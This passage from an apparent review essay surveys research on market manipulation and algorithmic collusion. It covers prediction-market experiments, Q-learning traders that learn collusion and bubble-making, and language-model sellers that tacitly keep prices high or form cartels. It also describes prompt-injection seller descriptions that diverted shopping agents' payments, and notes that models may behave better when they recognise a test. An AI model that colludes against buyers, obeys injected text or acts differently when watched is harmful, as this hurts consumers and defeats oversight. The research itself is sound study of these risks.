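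The reward for correcting a price also matters, and on Manifold it was tiny. An automated market maker there holds $y$ shares that pay out on "yes" and $n$ that pay out on "no". In the simplest case it quotes

$$p = \frac{n}{n+y}$$

and keeps the product $yn$ constant after each trade. Suppose it holds 1,000 of each, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, so the price is 50 per cent. Pushing it to 55 costs 105.5 units of Manifold's currency and buys 201 shares. If 50 per cent is the correct probability, those shares are worth 100.5 on average, so the push costs the manipulator 5 units, or five cents at the rate of the time. A trader who put up 95.5 units to push the price all the way back would expect to gain the same five cents. Few people would research a question for that, though an AI agent that cost almost nothing to run might.

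The amount of money opposing traders have also limits how much of a price manipulation they reverse. Rasooly and Rozzi model traders who dislike risk, disagree about the probability and account for their own effect on the price. They dropped the price-taking assumption because a model in which nobody can move the price cannot describe what happens after somebody does. With eleven traders who have 100 units each, only about 40 per cent of a five-point push disappears, because nobody wants to stake everything on a correction. More traders bring more money to push back with. The effect lasts longer if traders shift their opinions towards the market price, and none of it disappears if they adopt the price as their opinion. The price is much harder to move when traders broadly agree beforehand, as racetrack regulars may.

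The Manifold results mostly fit the model. The table shows the gap after a week, in percentage points. Metaculus is a separate forecasting site, so when a question also appeared there, traders could check the price against an outside estimate.

| Feature of the market | Gap where present or high | Gap where absent or low | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
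| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Total volume of trade | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Even in the busiest groups, a clear gap remained after a week.

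Knowing about a manipulator helps traders discount its orders, but Iowa's traders corrected the price without any such warning. The knowledge can also do harm. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers who could base decisions on a market price used the price too little when manipulators were present. Suspicion led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the price.

### Larger traders and stakes outside the market

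Rasooly and Rozzi think they underestimated what a manipulator could do, because they made only one trade in each market, always of the same size. A patient manipulator could repeat its trades and vary their size. They also expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a high-value market, where reversing it costs more and a large trade looks better informed. They have not tested this. The TradeSports episodes give some reason to doubt it, although a fall of 44 points in three minutes may have been too extreme for traders to believe.

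Researchers can test larger interventions cheaply by simulating traders. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) study how long a "whale" with a large budget and a biased valuation can distort a price when other agents follow the crowd or stubbornly keep their own views. *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) rebuilds Veiga and Vorsatz's first market with software agents in place of the students. These agents have psychological traits fixed in advance, so the simulation cannot establish how real traders would react.

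The researchers who ran the field experiments in Iowa and on Manifold also had nothing to gain elsewhere from a false price. Hanson, Oprea and Porter's paid traders did stand to gain from one, but the experimenters set the size of the reward. A trader in a real market can choose how large a position to hold, and may need the false price for only a moment. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who hold a contract on an asset's price and trade the asset itself just before the contract settles. A fall as brief as the one on TradeSports would be long enough for this strategy.

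## Simulations of trading algorithms that learn by trial and error

In most of the experiments described so far, someone decided in advance that a trader would try to move the price. Simulations with learning algorithms can show whether this behavior arises without such a decision. The researcher rewards the algorithms only for trading profit and watches what strategies they find. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have run two such studies. The algorithms learned to collude in the first and to manipulate in the second.

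### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. Each estimate is the algorithm's current guess at the long-run payoff from that action. If the algorithm takes action $x$ in situation $s$, earns a profit $\pi$ and finds itself in situation $s'$, it changes one entry in the table:

$$Q(s,x)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\Big].$$

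The forgetting rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest experience, and $\rho$ is the value of a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. Suppose the old estimate is 1,000, the profit is 60, and the best estimate in the new situation is 1,100. If $\rho = 0.95$, the value based on the latest experience is $60 + 0.95 \times 1{,}100 = 1{,}105$. If $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate rises only to $0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}105 = 1{,}001.05$.

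The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes it picks one at random, and it does so less often as training goes on. It has no model of the market or of other traders.

### Two informed algorithms in one market

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put two such algorithms into a version of Kyle's market. Both know the asset's true value $v$, which has a mean $\bar v$ of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. They submit orders at the same time as noise traders. The asset pays out at the end of the period, and a new one replaces it.

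The market also contains investors who ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above, and their combined demand is $-\xi(p-\bar v)$. The market maker sees the total order $y$ from the speculators and noise traders, and wants both to avoid holding a large inventory and to set an accurate price. With a weight $\theta$ on accuracy, it sets

$$p=\bar v+\frac{\xi}{\xi^2+\theta}\,y+\frac{\theta}{\xi^2+\theta}\big(E[v\mid y]-\bar v\big).$$

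In the main simulations $\xi = 500$ and $\theta = 0.1$, so the last term is negligible and the price is almost exactly $1 + y/500$. The speculators then face the same problem as Cournot's two sellers, because each one's order worsens the price for both. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows what happens if the asset is worth 2 and noise traders' orders are zero.

| Behaviour of the two speculators | Order of each | Price | Profit of each |
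|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 250.0 | 2.00 | 0.0 |
| Nash equilibrium of a single period | 166.7 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| Three quarters of the possible gain from collusion | 145.8 | 1.58 | 60.8 |
| Perfect cartel | 125.0 | 1.50 | 62.5 |

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how far average profits rise from the Nash level (a score of 0) towards the cartel level (a score of 1). Profits at the Nash level already reflect ordinary market power. With two speculators, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than the Nash level, so a high score can mean a small increase in profit. With nine speculators, a cartel would earn 178 per cent more.

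Each algorithm takes as input the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. It chooses among 15 order sizes, so its table has 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting. Each session continued until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

### Collusion through punishment

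In a quiet market, where noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score was about 0.75 and profits were about 10 per cent above the Nash level. The algorithms had learned a price-trigger strategy, in which they hold back while the price moves only moderately in response to news and trade aggressively after it has moved a lot.

The algorithms learn this indirectly. Early in training, both often choose at random, and large orders do best against a random rival. As random choices become rarer, both therefore trade aggressively, which drives profits down. Each algorithm then lowers its estimates for aggressive trading after a large price move. It also learns that trading aggressively after a moderate move leads to this unprofitable situation. Eventually it rates restraint more highly after moderate moves, partly because it has rarely updated its estimates for restraint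 there since early training, when profits were higher. Once both algorithms hold back, price moves stay moderate, so they continue to hold back.

Aggressive trading still looks best after a large move, and this serves as the punishment. When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for one period, it profited at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

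Dou and colleagues also made the price jump by adding an unexpected order from noise traders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off punishments of about the same size, which were much weaker a period later. When they removed the previous price from what the algorithms could see, the score fell to zero, because the algorithms had been using the price to monitor each other.

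A regulator would seldom see a punishment, and would mostly see two firms trading cautiously on good information. Dou and colleagues fitted a theoretical price-trigger strategy to these results, and in the fitted strategy, noise alone would start a punishment only about once in 1,300 periods.

The result depends on how the algorithms are tuned. Dou and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the forgetting rate and the speed at which random choices die out. Five combinations had scores of 0.6 or more, and the other eleven had scores between 0.2 and 0.4. Scores also fell when speculators cared less about future profits, as expected if the threat of punishment sustains collusion, and when there were more than about four speculators.

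### Restraint through bad luck

When the market is noisy, with noise traders' orders having a standard deviation of 100, a speculator can infer much less from the price about what the other speculator did. Dou and colleagues prove that punishment cannot sustain collusion if there is enough noise. The algorithms in these simulations did not punish each other, but they still earned more than the Nash profit.

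The explanation is a learning bias. A large order does very badly if noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. The algorithm then underestimates that order's value and avoids it, so it seldom corrects the estimate. If the order does unusually well, the algorithm keeps using it until the estimate falls back to a realistic level. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and because large orders are more exposed to luck, the algorithm becomes biased against them. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

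A rough calculation shows why noise matters so much. If both speculators hold back as in the third row of the table, either could gain about 1.95 per period by raising its order from 146 to 177. In the noisy market, the profit on the larger order has a standard deviation of about 35. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate of that profit in effect averages about 200 tries, which leaves a random error of about 2.5, more than the gain. In the quiet market, the error is only 0.0025.

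The high scores in the noisy market are less impressive than they look, however. The 15 order sizes run from just below the cartel's order to just above the Nash order. Two speculators who chose among them completely at random would score about 0.68, by the model's own formulas. With the baseline forgetting rate, the algorithms scored about 0.7, which is hardly different. Scores of 0.8 to 0.9 with faster forgetting are better evidence of a bias towards small orders, as is the fact that scores rise with the amount of noise. (The choice of order sizes can't explain the result in the quiet market, because there the score fell to zero once the algorithms could no longer see the previous price.)

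This second kind of collusion also gives each firm a reason to use a better algorithm. The next table shows one speculator's score in the noisy market for two of the forgetting rates that Dou and colleagues tested. An algorithm with a lower rate learns more accurately but more slowly.

| Own forgetting rate | Rival's rate is 0.001 | Rival's rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

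A firm earns more with the more accurate learning algorithm, whichever one its rival uses. But if both firms switch to it, both lose most of the gain from collusion. Dou and colleagues found that algorithms that also learned their own forgetting rates could settle on high forgetting rates together. Firms may be less restrained, since their engineers can test a more accurate algorithm against existing rivals and adopt it if it earns more.

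In their theory, punishment also fails in a quiet market if few investors ignore news. The market is then close to Kyle's original one, where informed traders have to hide in the noise. As predicted, simulations with $\xi = 5$ instead of 500 showed no punishment, but they are a weak test of this explanation because the market maker's estimate of the value still has a weight of only 0.4 per cent in the price, which leaves the market far from Kyle's. The main change is that speculators' orders are a hundred times smaller, so the same noise is a hundred times larger relative to them.

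### What collusion does to the price

In either kind of collusion, speculators trade less on what they know, so the price reflects less of their information. In the Nash equilibrium, the price moves two thirds of the way from its average to the true value. At a score of 0.75, it moves about 58 per cent of the way.

How much this matters to someone who reads the price depends on whether they know that the speculators are colluding. In the quiet market, a reader who knows can undo the distortion almost perfectly, since there is hardly any noise. A reader who expects the Nash equilibrium will see a price of 1.58 and infer a value of about 1.88 when the true value is 2. In the noisy market, even a reader who knows about the collusion loses some information. At a score of 0.75, the share of the variation in value that such a reader could infer from the price falls from about 91 to 88 per cent.

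Investors who ignore news bear the cost of collusion. In the noisy market, the two speculators together earn about 108 per period, 88 from these investors and 20 from noise traders. With a price impact of 0.002, noise traders lose $0.002 \times 100^2 = 20$ whether or not the speculators collude, although Dou and colleagues count these losses among the sources of the collusive profit.

The design of this first study leaves almost no room for manipulation. Every asset pays out its true value at the end of the period, so a speculator can't buy it now and resell it later. The speculator can also trade only in the direction of the news, so it can't sell on good news to mislead anyone. The investors on the other side do not learn from the price.

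### Algorithms that learn to create a bubble

The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), removes these limits. It describes a market that lasts for many periods and includes feedback traders, who follow trends, and arbitrageurs, who would trade against a wrong price but have limited means to do so. A few informed speculators again learn by trial and error, this time with a planning module that helps them anticipate how today's trades will affect later opportunities.

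Goldstein describes a typical path in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. After good news raises the asset's value, the speculators buy together and push the price up further than the news justifies, and feedback traders follow. The speculators then sell gradually, profiting at the feedback traders' expense, and the price returns to the true value. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news. Goldstein's "reactive" algorithms, which lack the planning module, did not learn this scheme in the same market.

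This is manipulation as well as collusion, because the speculators create a price rise that other traders mistake for a reason to buy. The result is stronger than if researchers had told an algorithm to manipulate the price or rewarded it for moving the price, because the speculators' only goal was profit. However, the market included traders they could exploit this way, and Dou reports that the speculators settled on such strategies when feedback trading was strong.

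Dou identifies two obstacles for the speculators. One is that the plan stops being worth following once the bubble is large. Suppose that in the earlier market, where each share traded moves the price by $0.002, two speculators each buy 500 shares at $102, feedback traders buy 1,500 more, and the price reaches $105. If both speculators wait another round, feedback traders will buy 200 more shares. But if either sells early, the price will fall, and the feedback traders will sell everything they bought.

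| Choice at a price of 105 | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait, then sell together | 700 | 700 |
| Both sell now | 500 | 500 |
| Only the first sells now | 1,000 | –1,000 |

Before the bubble forms, both agents would benefit from agreeing to wait. Once the price is at 105, each does better by selling, whatever the other does, so a plan that depends on waiting fails.

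The other obstacle is that deviations are hard to punish when no large bubble forms. Suppose the second speculator never buys. The first one's purchase then lifts the price only to 101, and if that rise doesn't attract feedback traders, the first speculator loses 500 dollars when it sells. It can't retaliate by crashing the price, because the second speculator owns no shares and wouldn't be hurt. In the first study, by contrast, a speculator could punish a rival in any period just by trading more.

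Repetition can help with both problems. In the example, a speculator that sells early gains 300 dollars now. If selling early ends all cooperation, the speculator loses 700 dollars on every later bubble, so it should wait if a dollar from the next bubble is worth at least 30 cents to it today. But speculators that can't see each other's trades have to work out from the price whether anyone has sold early.

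Dou reports that the algorithms solved the problem with "compounded price-trigger rules", and Goldstein notes that these resemble the first study's strategy but require more. In the example, a speculator would need more than one trigger. It would have to check after the first round that the price had reached 102, which shows that its partner has bought, and later that the price had not fallen, which shows that its partner has not sold. If either check failed, it would have to act differently at the next opportunity. Planning plausibly matters here because the initial purchase becomes profitable only after several later steps.

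The harm also differs from that in the first study. Collusion keeps the price too close to its average, whereas these bubbles make it more volatile by pushing it past the asset's true value and then back. Someone who read the price at its peak would overestimate the asset's value, and a firm that invested based on that price might not be able to undo the mistake.

### Manipulation by a single algorithm

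An algorithm may not need partners or followers to profit from moving the price if, as in Huberman and Stanzl's analysis, the lasting impact of a trade is not proportional to its size. Suppose impact grows with the square root of the order, so that trading 100 shares moves the price by 1 dollar and trading 900 moves it by only 3. Starting from a price of 100 dollars, the algorithm buys nine lots of 100 shares at prices from 101 to 109, for an average of 105. It then sells all 900 at once at 106 and makes 900 dollars.

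*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) tests whether an algorithm can find opportunities for price manipulation on its own. It compares a learning agent with a more traditional strategy that is given the form of the market's price impact but has to estimate the parameters from limited data. The agent found profitable manipulation without being given the form, even with a fairly small amount of training data, as long as prices were not too volatile. A firm could therefore end up manipulating a market by setting its software to reduce trading costs or increase profit.

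A real market may offer the agent no opportunity to exploit if price impact is close to proportional, or if other traders adjust once they notice the pattern.

Researchers have used similar methods for at least a decade to study why traders manipulate. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it intends to cancel. The aim was to find out what makes spoofing attractive, so that regulators could predict and counter it. Because the study set out to model spoofing, it is weaker evidence of whether a general-purpose trading algorithm would discover it.

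### Would the same thing happen in a real market?

People may behave differently in a laboratory experiment than they would outside it. Goldstein argues that this worry hardly applies to algorithms, since "they do not know the difference between the two", and concludes that the simulation results are quite credible as a guide to real markets.

The algorithms in these studies can't tell a simulation from a real market, because the table of prices and orders they use doesn't record which one they are in. That assumption is less safe for traders built on language models, which often recognise when someone is testing them and might behave better as a result. But even a simple algorithm that behaves the same way in both settings will produce different results if the real market differs from the simulated one.

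Training time is one large difference between these simulations and real markets. Dou and colleagues suggest treating each asset as an option or future that is about to expire. If one expired every trading day, the fastest sessions, at 20 million periods, would take about 79,000 years. At one per second, they would still take more than three years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout. Real firms would therefore have to do most of the training in their own simulators. Two algorithms trained separately would lack the shared history through which Dou and colleagues' speculators learned to respond to each other, and nobody has shown that they would collude when they first met. This objection is weaker for manipulation by a single algorithm, which needs no partner and can apparently learn from much less data.

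Because these algorithms are simple, the simulations could understate some effects of more advanced AI traders and overstate others. In the quiet market, giving the algorithms a longer history of prices and orders made collusion stronger, so more capable systems might collude better than these did. In the noisy market, collusion comes from poor learning, so more accurate learners would compete instead of colluding. The type of algorithm also mattered for bubbles, which planning algorithms created and reactive ones did not.

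The weakest point of the second study is probably that its feedback traders follow a rule, whereas real investors who keep losing money in bubbles may stop buying into them. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a simulated stock market with traders that learn from experience. Traders who had never been through a bubble bought into short-term trends and made bubbles larger. Those who had been through one traded on the asset's underlying value instead, which tended to reduce later bubbles and sometimes prevented them. Speculators who rely on feedback traders might therefore run out of traders to exploit.

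The protection may not last. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bubbles become more likely again as memory of the last one fades. New investors also keep arriving, so a patient manipulator could wait for them.

There is little evidence from real markets to help settle the matter. An undated article in HKUST Business School Magazine, written when Gary Gensler still chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported no evidence that collusion between AI systems had harmed financial markets. This is only mildly reassuring because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. They therefore can't compare markets with and without learning algorithms, and price-trigger collusion that works well produces very few punishments to observe.

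## Experiments with language-model agents in simulated markets

The Q-learning traders colluded only after millions of periods of practice. Agents built on large language models are already trained when they enter a market, so they can form a strategy within a few hundred periods, and researchers can watch it develop in the plans the agents write.

### Two sellers that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set the prices of competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next period. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that its rival was also a program.

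Unit cost in this market is 1.00, which is what price-taking firms would charge. The products differ a little, so each firm has some market power, and the single-period Nash price is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. GPT-4 agents ended up above the Nash price with both sets of instructions. Their prices averaged 1.69 with instructions that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. With instructions that emphasized profit instead, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the price averaged 1.79.

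The agents' notes often warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. It charged about 0.04 more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

Actual retaliation was mild. Under the instructions that stressed profit, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was followed by a cut of only 0.01 by its rival in the next period. Prices were also sticky, so a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.02. If both firms charge 1.80, each earns 32.7 per period by the study's formulas. If one permanently cuts its price to 1.65, the rival's price gradually falls to 1.77 and the first firm earns 34.8. Undercutting would therefore have raised a firm's profit, unless rivals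 punish large cuts more harshly than this average suggests. When Fish and colleagues paired two agents with different instructions, the one that had read about undercutting charged less and earned more.

Keeping prices high in this way is tacit collusion, but the agents' caution seems to have sustained it at least as much as any effective punishment did.

### Sellers that hold back output

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The agents saw total output, the price and their own results, but not the formulas behind them. GPT-4 found the Nash strategy in all three runs against a program that always played it, and also found it against a program that always chose the best reply to the previous period.

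Two GPT-4 agents behaved differently when they met each other. In nine runs of 300 periods, they invested close to the Nash amount but sometimes produced only half the Nash output. Average prices ranged from 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent above the Nash price. (The abstract mentions prices "up to 200% above" Nash, but the results support a peak of about 200 per cent *of* the Nash price.)

Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents held back deliberately, since the same model could find the optimum against other opponents. That result makes incompetence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the optimum is harder to find against another agent that is also experimenting than against a predictable program.

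With five firms of unequal size, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest, with 5 per cent of the market, produced more than its Nash quantity and at times earned over twice its Nash profit. Prices fell when the researchers replaced the largest firm's agent with the best-reply program, and came close to the Nash level when they replaced the agents of the two largest firms. The best-reply program still uses its market power, but it doesn't hold back output further to encourage other firms to do the same.

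### What the agents can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Two sellers are enough to push the Nash price down almost to unit cost, so ordinary market power cannot explain a high price. Most of the conventional learning algorithms they tested ended up pricing near unit cost.

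The results for language-model agents depended heavily on the information they received. Some agents saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every period. When two of these agents competed, buyers kept only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. Buyers kept 95 per cent when both agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 periods. In a separate test with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the excess over the Nash price. A firm could therefore make its agent more or less competitive without changing the model or giving it any instructions about rivals.

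Bichler and colleagues also put agents with different information into the same market, using Gemini 3 Flash. In one run, an agent with the full history stayed at the highest allowed price, 0.36, for the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price two thirds of the time, undercut it by one step the rest of the time, and took 66 per cent of the profit. In another run, where the rival could not see the first agent's price, the first agent kept returning to a high price and dipping below its rival to win customers back. The researchers call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest".

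This comes close to manipulation, because the rival learns from the first agent's high price that it can charge a lot, and the first agent then undercuts the rival. But what the rival learned was mostly true, since it earned 71 per cent of the profit in the last 100 periods.

In another single run, a language-model agent competed with a seller that followed a simple rule, raising its price after every sale and lowering it after every failure to sell. From the third period on, the agent matched this seller's price. The two split the customers, so the rule-based seller kept making sales and raising its price, and both reached the price ceiling by period 21. The agent influenced the sales signal that determined the other seller's price, but both sellers gained, and the buyers paid more without believing anything false.

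The table shows the main results on price. In the runs by Bichler and colleagues, "informed" agents are those that saw the full price history.

| Experiment | Sellers | Runs of 300 periods | Nash price | Average price late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-4, undercutting mentioned | 2 | 21 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2, profit stressed | 2 | 21 | 1.47 | 1.79 |
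| Deshpande and Jacobson, GPT-4 | 2 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.1 to over 1.8 |
| Deshpande and Jacobson, GPT-4 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.12 to 1.32 |
| Bichler and colleagues, all informed | 3 | 1 | about 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Bichler and colleagues, all informed | 4 | 1 | about 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Bichler and colleagues, mixed information | 3 | 1 each of three set-ups | about 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.12 |

Adding firms doesn't guarantee lower prices. But one run of each kind is too few to conclude that four informed agents collude better than three.

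### A seller that breaks ranks

High prices are harder to sustain if some sellers will not go along with them. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) analysed this mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. In their model, $N$ sellers with no costs compete repeatedly, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheapest seller wins each round. The AI agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which allows for very high prices. Then a person replaces one agent and follows a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that in the long run no single fixed price would have earned noticeably more.

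Suppose this seller had been earning an equal share of the income, at most $1/N$ per round. In a Nash equilibrium it cannot gain by switching strategy, so it still earns at most $1/N$ afterwards. And since no fixed price $p$ would have done better,

$$p \cdot \Pr(\text{rivals' lowest price} > p) \le \frac{1}{N}.$$

The rivals' prices therefore cannot be high very often. Adding up these limits over all values of $p$ shows that the average market price is at most

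$$\frac{1}{N}+\int_{1/N}^{1}\frac{dp}{Np}=\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

If one of 100 sellers switches, the price falls to 0.06 or less. The limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.85 with two, so the theorem offers buyers little protection in the two-seller markets above. If five sellers switch, the price is at most 0.09, however large the market.

The proof does not require a human seller, so an algorithm with the same property would have the same effect. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a conventional learning algorithm that could see its rival's prices priced just below an informed language-model agent and took 71 per cent of the profit. The language-model agent gave up its high price after about 200 periods. The theorem also assumes that the remaining agents keep their original strategies. If they can adapt to who has departed, the price can stay high in a market of any size.

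### Sellers that lie to shopping agents

In these pricing games, the agents communicate only through prices or output. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets where agents shopping on people's behalf exchanged messages with agents selling for restaurants or building contractors. The largest market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The researchers tested the shopping agents by writing deceptive descriptions for some businesses. These included fake awards, invented reviews, and warnings that rivals' food was unsafe. Other descriptions used prompt injection (text disguised as an instruction to the model) to tell the agents to buy from the deceptive business.

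Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the deceptive business. All of these models are more than a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

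Allen and Gale call this information-based manipulation, and it doesn't require the seller to move a price. Sellers could also win customers without deceiving anyone, by answering quickly, even if their offer was worse. Across all the models, shopping agents chose the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones.

### Price wars and fake sellers

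*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports price wars rather than collusion in a market where five firms sold one product for 365 simulated days. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, 87 per cent went bankrupt after undercutting each other below unit cost, and with GPT-5.4, 67 per cent did. No firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and the average price those firms charged was 1.94 times unit cost. Each figure comes from three runs.

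A price-taking firm would stop restocking if it expected to sell below unit cost, so the failing firms were not behaving as price-takers. The outcome resembles predatory pricing because the survivors later charged more than three times unit cost. However, Karten and colleagues describe a race to undercut rather than a plan to eliminate rivals.

Instructing firms to hold their prices above cost and not follow competitors down could prevent many bankruptcies. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, was then trained to do this better. When firms using the trained model were present, 68 per cent of the other firms survived, compared with none before training.

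Whether buyers benefited is unclear. The trained firms kept the price near 2 dollars. If about 30 customers a day each bought one unit, the average cost including overheads would have been about 1.33 dollars before tax. Karten and colleagues rate models with a score for "economic alignment", which rewards stability, survival, profit and the detection of fraud, but has no term for low prices. A cartel with steady high prices would do well on the market-stability part. The trained model's top score of 0.79, against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4, therefore doesn't show that buyers benefited.

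Their other market has twelve sellers of used cars and twelve buyers. One controller runs several of the seller accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones. When bad reviews ruin an account's reputation, the controller replaces the account with a new one that starts with a good rating. This corrupts reputation as a shared signal, because the new account doesn't carry the old one's bad reviews.

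The controller got less than 5 per cent of sellers' revenue with three fake accounts among the twelve, and 10 to 17 per cent with nine. The buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, partly by buying less, as bids fell from about ten to six per round. Training raised the small model's detection rate from 88 to 92 per cent.

### Traders that knowingly overpay

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) studied 14 language models in a market for shares. Each market lasted 20 periods and had either 20 agents running on the same model or 24 divided between two models. They told the agents that a share was always worth 14 and asked them to maximise their final wealth.

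Even so, average prices rose above 14 and then fell back. The typical error was about 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B and close to zero with DeepSeek V3. The tendency to form bubbles thus varies greatly even within one model family, and these results are a poor guide to models released since.

The agents followed trends, raising their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by 0.4 to 0.6 points for each percentage point that the price had just risen. They tended to trade on these forecasts. During bubbles, they more often wrote in their reasoning about buying an overpriced share to resell it. Dou's planning algorithms could exploit traders like these in the same way they exploited feedback traders.

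Ouyang and Sui then changed every agent's instructions to encourage or discourage one idea at a time. With the original instructions, they reported a figure of 16.96, which appears to be an average price, although the paper doesn't state the unit.

| Idea | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Buying overpriced shares to resell them | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Following recent price movements | 22.28 | 15.44 |
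| Believing that a new era justifies high prices | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Expecting past price changes to continue | 20.15 | 14.73 |

If these figures are prices, encouraging agents to buy for resale nearly tripled the overpricing, and discouraging them from doing so halved it. Many of the other 16 ideas made no clear difference. Encouraging agents to dislike losses almost eliminated the bubble.

All of these agents knew what a share was worth, so one that bought during a bubble in the hope of reselling at a higher price was betting on the others' behaviour rather than deceiving them about value. Each agent started with about 5 per cent of the shares, so a large order might have moved the price, but Ouyang and Sui did not test whether agents allowed for this. They had another language model score the agents' reasoning for 20 motives and biases, which did not include an intention to mislead other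 traders.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

The researchers introduced the false restaurant descriptions and the fake car sellers, so these experiments show how well buyers resist deception, but not whether a selling agent would choose to deceive. Similarly, some of the bubbles among Ouyang and Sui's traders grew because the instructions encouraged speculation, though with certain models severe bubbles formed without encouragement.

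In other cases, the design of the market made exploitation easy but did not require it, as with the rule that raised its price after every sale. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, learning independently, found strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. That is closer to unprompted manipulation, though exploiting a bias need not involve a false signal.

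There is much better evidence that language-model agents collude without being told to. Besides the pricing experiments, Karten and colleagues cite a simulation of a vending-machine business by the company Andon Labs, in which leading models formed price cartels on their own.

None of these experiments shows a language-model agent placing orders it intended to cancel, distorting a prediction market or trading to mislead others on its own initiative. But they gave agents few opportunities to do so. Ouyang and Sui's traders submitted their orders simultaneously and could not withdraw them, which ruled out spoofing. No trader had private information about a share's value, so a large purchase could not pass for an insider's trade. Agents did earn 5 units of cash for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price, so they could have gained by pushing the price towards their own forecasts.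 Ouyang and Sui do not report whether any tried.

A real test of manipulation would let agents cancel visible orders, give some of them private information or a contract that pays more when the price rises, and instruct them only to make money. Researchers would also need to examine what the agents did, not just what they wrote. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

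## Court cases and market records of large traders

Court cases can provide evidence that simulations lack, such as which contracts a trader held elsewhere and what traders wrote to colleagues while placing orders.

### Buying up silver

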